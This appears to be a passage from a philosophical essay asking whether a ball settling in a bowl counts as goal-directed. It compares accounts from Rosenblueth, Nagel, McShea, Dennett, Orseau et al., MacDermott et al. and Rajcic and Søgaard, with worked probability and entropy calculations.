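A torpedo can also miss without a decoy, by overcorrecting. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that swings past its goal, then swings further past it with each correction. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Suppose the torpedo's correction at each step is K times its distance from a stationary ship. With K = 0.5, a distance of 4 becomes 2 and then 1. With K = 2.5, it becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5.

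Flint's program can also miss the minimum in a less obvious way. If its first estimate is exactly 0, the slope formula gives 0 and the program stops immediately, on top of the hump between the two minima. But a ball balanced on a hump of the same shape would stay there too. A ball can also miss "the lowest point" by stopping in the higher of two dips, as shown earlier in the grading of descriptions by how they can fail.

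In James's example, the filings miss their target, because the lowest-energy position the card allows is against the magnet, which they could reach only by going around the card's edge. They reach only the lowest energy available without first moving away from the magnet, and friction with the table can keep them from reaching even that. Being able to miss a target therefore doesn't distinguish any of the five systems from the others.

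A moving target does not distinguish the torpedo from the ball in the way one might hope. If the ship sails at a steady speed v, the torpedo in the equation above ends up trailing it by a distance of v. Rosenblueth and colleagues note that a cat runs towards where the mouse will be, and a torpedo that aimed v ahead of the ship would close the gap in the same way. An ordinary ball predicts nothing, but in a bowl that slides steadily across a table, the honey carries it along and it still settles at the lowest point. By this measure the ball does better than the simple torpedo, and better than an amoeba, which Rosenblueth and colleagues say merely follows its source.

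### Nagel's torpedo and McShea's fields

Nagel thought the torpedo differs from the ball in how its parts are organized. In Lee and McShea's summary of his account, when the ship moves, the angle of the sound field changes, and several parts of the torpedo respond to one another and together turn the rudder to restore the course. The ball has no internal mechanism of this kind. Nagel's account fits the stricter information rule, since one part has to pick up the signal and another has to act on it.

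McShea (2023) objects in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* that Nagel had no principled way to separate processes that simple natural law explains from those that need an independent mechanism. An engine's governor obeys natural laws, and so does the factory that made it. The objection is sound against a distinction based on laws but has less force against one based on parts, because an engineer can disconnect a torpedo's microphone from its rudder and leave both in working order.

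In McShea's alternative, field theory, a goal-directed entity moves inside a larger physical structure, a field, that guides it from outside. The field must extend well beyond the entity and stay stable for a long time compared with the entity's movements. Sea turtles, for example, use the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched. If a current drags a turtle off course, the field is still around it, so it can correct its path.

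Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, support this with experiments on dung beetles, which roll their dung in a straight line away from the pile so that other beetles can't steal it. Beetles fitted with shields that blocked their view of the night sky became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines. Babcock and McShea conclude that the beetle's nerves and muscles are essential for turning, but that information about which way to turn comes from outside.

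On this view, the ball in a gravitational field and the torpedo in a sound field have the same basic structure. A billiard ball struck by another doesn't, because a collision acts only at one spot. McShea accepts that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed to some degree and takes it as a reason to broaden the concept. He can do so without contradiction because he offers no definition, only the claim that all known goal-directed systems have this structure. A car could in principle reach its destination by following a stored list of turns, with no field to guide it, but the slightest error would make it fail.

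A system's degree of goal-directedness depends on how many levels of guidance it contains. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, give the ball a single level, since nothing inside it guides anything else. A bacterium following a food gradient has some guidance nested within it, and a beetle has much more, along with separate systems for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and regulating its body. A torpedo would presumably rank above the ball. Nagel saw a difference in kind here, but McShea and Babcock place these systems on one long scale, with the ball near the bottom.

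Field theory allows both *de re* and *de dicto* targets, though McShea doesn't use those terms. He notes that a ship's sound leads a torpedo to that ship, while an advertisement for mortgages leads people towards buying a home, but no particular one. A rattlesnake's rattle sends a predator farther away, but not to any particular place.

But the theory has no rule for naming a target. Gravity alone pulls the ball straight down, so the bowl must be part of what guides it to the lowest point. Babcock and McShea allow this, since they count solid structures, such as the sloping bank that directs rain into a lake, as fields. Reshaping the bowl then changes the field, and the ball goes wherever the new field leads. If the target is "wherever the field leads", the ball passes in every bowl for the same reason every system passes with T(θ) = E(θ).

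McShea insists that a goal-directed process can fail to reach its goal, which requires a way to identify the goal independently of the field. The turtle's goal can be identified as the beach where it hatched, so if someone distorted the magnetic field around the turtle and it swam to a different beach, it would have gone astray. Nothing comparable in the ball's history makes position 0 or the lowest point its goal, so we can't say whether reshaping the bowl has led it astray.

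## Requiring the target to predict, and accepting that it depends on the observer

The ball's history doesn't determine what its target is, but an analyst can still ask which target helps predict where the ball will go. On this proposal, a target description is admissible only if it predicts behaviour better than an account that mentions no goals. A target copied from the result should fail this test, because nobody can use it until the result is known.

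### Three ways to predict, and a lectern

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes the system will work as designed, as when someone predicts that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

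Dennett asks whether this last strategy excludes anything. The lectern in his lecture room could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He disqualifies the lectern because everyone already knew it would do nothing, and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit that.

"Wherever it stops" has the same fault. The phrase gives no position before someone releases the ball in a new bowl, so the observer has to work one out from the bowl's shape, using mechanics rather than the target. "The lowest point" is a better target because an observer who knows that the lowest point is at 2 can predict that the ball will settle there. But this target adds nothing to mechanics, since the equation dx/dt = −(x − 2) gives the same endpoint and also shows that a ball released at 3 comes within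 0.1 of it after 2.3 units of time.

But the same comparison could disqualify everything. The heater's equations predict 20°C as reliably as its dial does. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict human behavior by following every particle on Earth, without mentioning beliefs or desires. He argues that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and vocal cord vibrations, all with the same effect on the market, and a description of the particles leaves out what these have in common.

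He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone and tells her husband to pick up wine on his way home with his boss. The human, who hears her, predicts that a car will arrive within the hour, carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating a vast number of interactions along the route.

A fair comparison therefore has to consider how much each predictor needs to know. Someone who reads the heater's dial can predict 20°C in any weather within its range, while someone who adds up the heat flows needs the outdoor temperature, the leak rate and the heat supply. For the ball's endpoint, both predictors need only the position of the lowest point. This seems to separate the two systems, but an engineer who reads the heater's control law, du/dt = c(20 − T), can also predict 20°C without knowing the weather,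 because the law lets the room rest only at that temperature. It is hard to say whether this prediction counts as mechanics or as a statement of the heater's goal, because the law contains the target.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a system as a device if a rule gives its outputs directly from its inputs, and as an agent if it chooses outputs that maximize some function, with occasional errors. The observer lists possible devices and possible goals, gives each a weight, and calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each list. Call these probabilities M_d and M_g. If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives

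P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Three informal examples show the intended results. Newtonian physics explains a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. For AlphaGo, the goal description does better, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

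In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, which are the goals. The devices choose each move based on the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the previous move. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Devices | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
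| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of 6.9 in the second row makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The third row shows that a clumsy path can still be evidence of a goal if the destination is hard to reach. The fourth row depends on the extra assumption that agents sometimes change their goals. Without it, the goals score 92.1, and the same path would be attributed to a device.

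The lists matter just as much. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the calculation never tested that description.

### The ball gets a score

Their formulas also apply to a simple version of the ball, which moves one cell left or right at each step along a line of cells. The only goal on the list is the lowest point, and a device can detect which side is lower. The observer begins with no idea how the device responds or how often the ball makes mistakes in pursuing the goal. Ten steps to the left, all of them downhill, therefore have a probability of 1/11 under both the devices and the goal. The probability that the ball is an agent is one half.

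Now release the ball again from the other side, for ten steps to the right. The devices have to learn a second habit, so their probability is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The goal covers both sides with a single error rate and gives 1/21. The result is

P(agent) = (1/21) / (1/21 + 1/121) ≈ 0.85.

With a hundred steps on each side, the probability rises to 0.98. It rises because the observer's devices treat left and right as unrelated while the goal does not, even though the ball is no more purposeful than before. If the observer instead records each move as "downhill" or "uphill" and ignores the side, a device also needs only one habit, and the probability returns to one half. A verdict of "no better than mechanics" therefore depends on which mechanical rules the observer has thought to include.

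Including every possible rule creates a different problem. Orseau and colleagues consider a list of all computable devices, weighted by the lengths of their programs. By the invariance theorem, describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. They suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. But this scheme doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. It is hard to see what would determine the size of that penalty apart from the desired verdicts. They describe the resulting probability as subjective because it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

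### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a result that any such test must account for. They represent a system by its policy and ask whether that policy is the best possible one for some combination of goal and environment. The environment is the one that, on this interpretation, the system believes it is in, which need not be the real one.

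Every system is optimal for at least one such combination. If the system is deterministic, there is a combination for which nothing else is optimal. It describes an invented world in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently destroys its chance of success. This is like defining the target as "wherever it stops", with an added belief that makes the behaviour rational. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, gives the formal treatment.

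McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because being optimal for something can't distinguish agents from other systems. The result is most damaging to tests that require only consistency. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes such a test as an alternative to comparing predictions. The test checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with having beliefs, updating them and acting on them to reach a goal. This constrains the system's internal states, which the theorem doesn't take into account. But if an analyst looks only at outward behaviour, a consistent interpretation always exists.

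The theorem is less of a problem for Orseau and colleagues' test, because a goal invented to copy the behaviour has too long a description, as it does under Kosoy's measure, and so gains no advantage over describing the system as a device. McGregor and colleagues agree that such a goal would rarely be a useful explanation of a real agent. Their framework can't yet rank one interpretation above another, but they suspect that limits on what agents can remember and compute will provide a way to do so.

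### Scoring a goal against chance

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, uses a different rival. It compares a goal's predictions with random choice. Suppose a system observes s and chooses d from n options, and the proposed goal is a utility function U. The goal predicts each choice with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

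where the sum covers all n options and β measures how consistently the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. If π is the system's actual policy, the score is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

Fitting β to the behaviour allows an incompetent system to have a goal. When there are several decisions, their scores add up.

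In the worked example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which sees it and moves towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The goal predicts a move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β is log 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is exactly one bit. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and they mention that one could attach a minus sign to such cases.

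Suppose we divide the ball's range into 50 intervals, treat the interval where it settles as its choice, and assign higher utility to lower ground. The ball always chooses the lowest interval, so "the lowest point" scores log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, the maximum for a choice among 50 intervals. "Position 0" scores zero if the bowl's lowest point is equally likely to be in any interval. The measure separates the two descriptions, but it favours the one that moves with the bowl. Mechanics predicts the same result, but this doesn't lower the score because the measure doesn't compare the target's predictions with those of mechanics.

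It does defend against the target "wherever it stops". MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, so they let the analyst define utility over other variables, such as the resulting states. For the ball, that means defining utility over height instead of position. This removes the copied target, but only because the analyst has decided that position is the action and height is the result.

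### The wasp in the trap

An implausible target can also predict behavior better than a plausible one. The online essay *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. "It wants sugar" should explain this reasonably well, but "it wants to end up in the trap" ranks higher on most measures of accuracy and simplicity.

For example, suppose nine in ten wasps that enter the trap die there. The trap description gives death a probability of 0.9. Under the sugar description, a competent wasp drinks and leaves, so death has a probability of 0.1. Over ten wasps, the trap description scores about 25 bits higher. The same problem arises with a chess program that usually loses, since "it is trying to lose" predicts its results better than "it is trying to win".

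The essay's remedy is to attribute limitations along with the goal. An observer can say that the wasp wants sugar but understands traps poorly, and that the chess program wants to win but can examine only a limited number of positions per move. Mistaken beliefs can be limitations too. Suppose poisonous berries are worth −100 to an animal and sweet ones +2, and it can't tell them apart. If more than about one berry in fifty is poisonous, the animal should avoid them all, and it would seem to dislike sweet berries to an observer who can tell the difference.

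This is a sensible repair for the wasp, but it should also require a goal to improve on the predictions of the limitations alone. Otherwise, an analyst could say that the ball wants to stay at position 0 but can move only downhill. That account predicts every path correctly in every bowl. However, "it can move only downhill" predicts the same paths by itself, so neither position 0 nor the lowest point can improve on it. The wasp's goal does improve the predictions, because "it can't find its way out of traps" doesn't predict that the wasp will fly to sugar in the first place. The heater remains a borderline case because its control law, listed as a limitation, already contains the number 20.

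Another safeguard is to measure the limitations separately. Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimate what a language model can do in controlled tasks, then calculate how well a system with those abilities would perform if it fully used them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that they found a measurable difference between goal-directedness and performance. It also describes a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that behaviour is weaker evidence of a system's goals when the system's internal model of the world differs from the real environment. The paper itself judges behaviour against both the agent's internal beliefs and the facts. For the wasp, that would mean checking whether anything in its nervous system represents the trap as closed.

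A simpler experiment would place sugar in an open dish next to an empty trap. The sugar description predicts that the wasp will go to the dish, and the trap description predicts that it will go to the trap. The trap description did better only because the sugar and the trap had always been in the same place.

### The black hole collector

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard test MacDermott and colleagues' measure with deliberately awkward cases. In one, they replace the cheese with a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it moves, so a mouse whose goal is to collect black holes behaves no differently from one that moves at random.

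This is a weak objection to the measure. All the mouse's options have the same utility, so predicting from the goal gives each the same probability, and the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero whenever a system can't affect the utility. That is reasonable here, since the mouse's arrival is evidence only about the hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse affects the utility depends on how the analyst models the situation. A model that recorded the time of arrival could give one direction an advantage.

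Their reply matters more for the ball than for the mouse. A bowl resembles a mild black hole, because the ball ends at the lowest point whichever way someone pushes it. If the analyst treats the direction of the first push as the choice and the resting place as the result, the choice makes no difference, and "the lowest point" scores zero. If the resting place is the choice, as in the earlier calculation, the same description scores 5.64 bits. The formula doesn't determine which of these counts as the ball's decision.

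Zero also seems the better score, because the ball doesn't select among alternatives. But an analyst who says so has already decided that the ball isn't an agent and chosen the variables accordingly.

### Cheese, this cheese, or the nearest cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard's other main difficulty is granularity, the problem of goals that differ only in how finely someone specifies them. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese today but not tomorrow.

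Predictive gain is biased towards the narrower goal. Suppose a mouse can go to any of four squares, two of which contain cheese, and always goes to the nearer piece. The goal "cheese" gives each cheese square a probability of one half and scores 1 bit. The goal "the nearest cheese" predicts the exact square and scores 2 bits. But the mouse may want either piece equally and choose the nearer one only because it is a shorter walk.

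MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment where a program had to reach a goal region on a 4-by-10 grid while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the program's score for the true goal fell, because a larger target is easier to hit. But when they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the program's behaviour, the score for that function stayed high. The program always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the one it had been built to maximize.

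This constraint penalizes large merged targets without a separate limit on size, but it encourages the opposite error of making targets too narrow, because a target scores better the more precisely it follows what the system happened to do. A penalty for longer descriptions can reduce this error, and new trials can rule out particular conditions. For example, if someone blocks the way to the nearer piece of cheese and the mouse goes to the other, "that piece" was the wrong target. But no finite set of trials rules out every extra condition, such as "cheese, until next March".

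Some different descriptions always lead to the same predictions. McGregor and colleagues note that someone may believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both beliefs describe the same state of the world. Their framework treats them as one belief. Similarly, "the lowest point" and "the point where the ground is level" pick out the same point in every simple bowl, so predictions about such bowls give no reason to prefer either description.

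Dennett thinks rival interpretations become scarce in practice as systems become more complicated. The control unit of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to temperature. If engineers gave it eyes to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would be hard to find another job it could do. He concludes that the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations is practically negligible for human beings. That is plausible for people, because many kinds of behavior give evidence of their goals, but the only evidence of the ball's target is where it rolls.

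### What the observer contributes

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They also argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is thin evidence for so general a conclusion because, as they acknowledge, a classifier may fail to find information that is there. They also accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them in suitable settings.

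Their conclusion conflates two kinds of dependence. A score of 5.64 bits depends on treating the resting place as the choice, height as the result and random choice as the rival. Once an analyst has stated these, anyone who checks the arithmetic will get the same answer. Dennett similarly writes that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective".

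Abel and colleagues give the most systematic account of what the observer has to supply. Their reference frame has four parts: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for what counts as adaptation. An observer has to supply all four for the ball. If the observer draws the boundary around the ball alone, the slope pushes the ball from outside the system, much as a wrecking ball knocks over a wall in their example. If the boundary also includes the bowl, the motion starts within the system.

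Several frames can be possible without the choice among them being arbitrary, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide it. The comparison with physics is also incomplete. Two physicists in relative motion assign a train different speeds, but a known rule converts one speed into the other, and they agree on some other quantities. Abel and colleagues offer no rule for converting judgments of agency between frames. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

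For the invariance test, the frame has to include the configuration space, the target and the range of mechanisms. Observers who share such a frame will agree on whether the ball passes the test. They can still disagree about which frame to use, and comparing predictive power settles that only if they also agree on the rival to compare against.

### Bedau's objections to human interest

A simpler form of observer-dependence would solve the equilibrium problem. Under it, a plastic and persistent system would be goal-directed only if people take a suitable interest in the state it maintains. Few people care where a marble stops, so marbles would not count as goal-directed, and the definition would not need any of the conditions on variables that Bedau rejects.

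He raises three objections to this. First, it would mean that goal-directed systems could not have existed before humans did. Second, most goals of most such systems interest nobody, and some undiscovered forms of life surely have goals that no one will ever know about. Third, caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal, since someone could watch anxiously for it to return to the bottom of the bowl without changing the marble or the bowl.

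These objections defeat a definition based on actual interest, but they are much weaker against one based on prediction. "It is looking for food" can predict an animal's movements better than a list of reflexes even if nobody is there to make the prediction, so an undiscovered animal can meet the definition. Anxiety about the marble also doesn't make "the lowest point" predict its movements any better. But a milder form of Bedau's first objection still applies if the goal-based description is compared with whatever rival account human observers happen to find manageable. The animal would then lose its goal once biologists became good enough at mechanics, and Dennett's Martian example was meant to make us reject that result.

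### Accepting dull optimizers

The research group Dovetail tends to accept simple attractors as dull optimizers. According to *Defining optimization*, they are dull because people are interested in optimization for being unusual, surprising or impressive, and a very simple system with an attractor is none of these.

This removes the need to exclude the ball, which caused most of Nagel's trouble. He worried that the term would no longer distinguish anything. Dovetail can answer by reserving the word "agent" for the interesting cases, but the definition of an agent then has to separate those cases from the rest, as Nagel wanted his own definition to do.

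The group is similarly unworried by trivial targets. It compares the claim that a system was optimizing for exactly what happened with the familiar point that some utility function fits any sequence of choices. The comparison is apt, and the group's confidence is reasonable for "wherever it stops", since that description predicts nothing and several constraints rule it out.

"The lowest point" is harder to dismiss as a target, because it isn't trivial (a ball can miss it) and it predicts where the ball will go. But even if we accept that the ball is a dull optimizer, we still have to decide what it optimizes. Suppose someone moves the bowl's lowest point from 0 to 2 and the ball follows. To report how robust the ball is, an analyst must choose whether its target is position 0, which it has just left, or the lowest point, which it has just reached.
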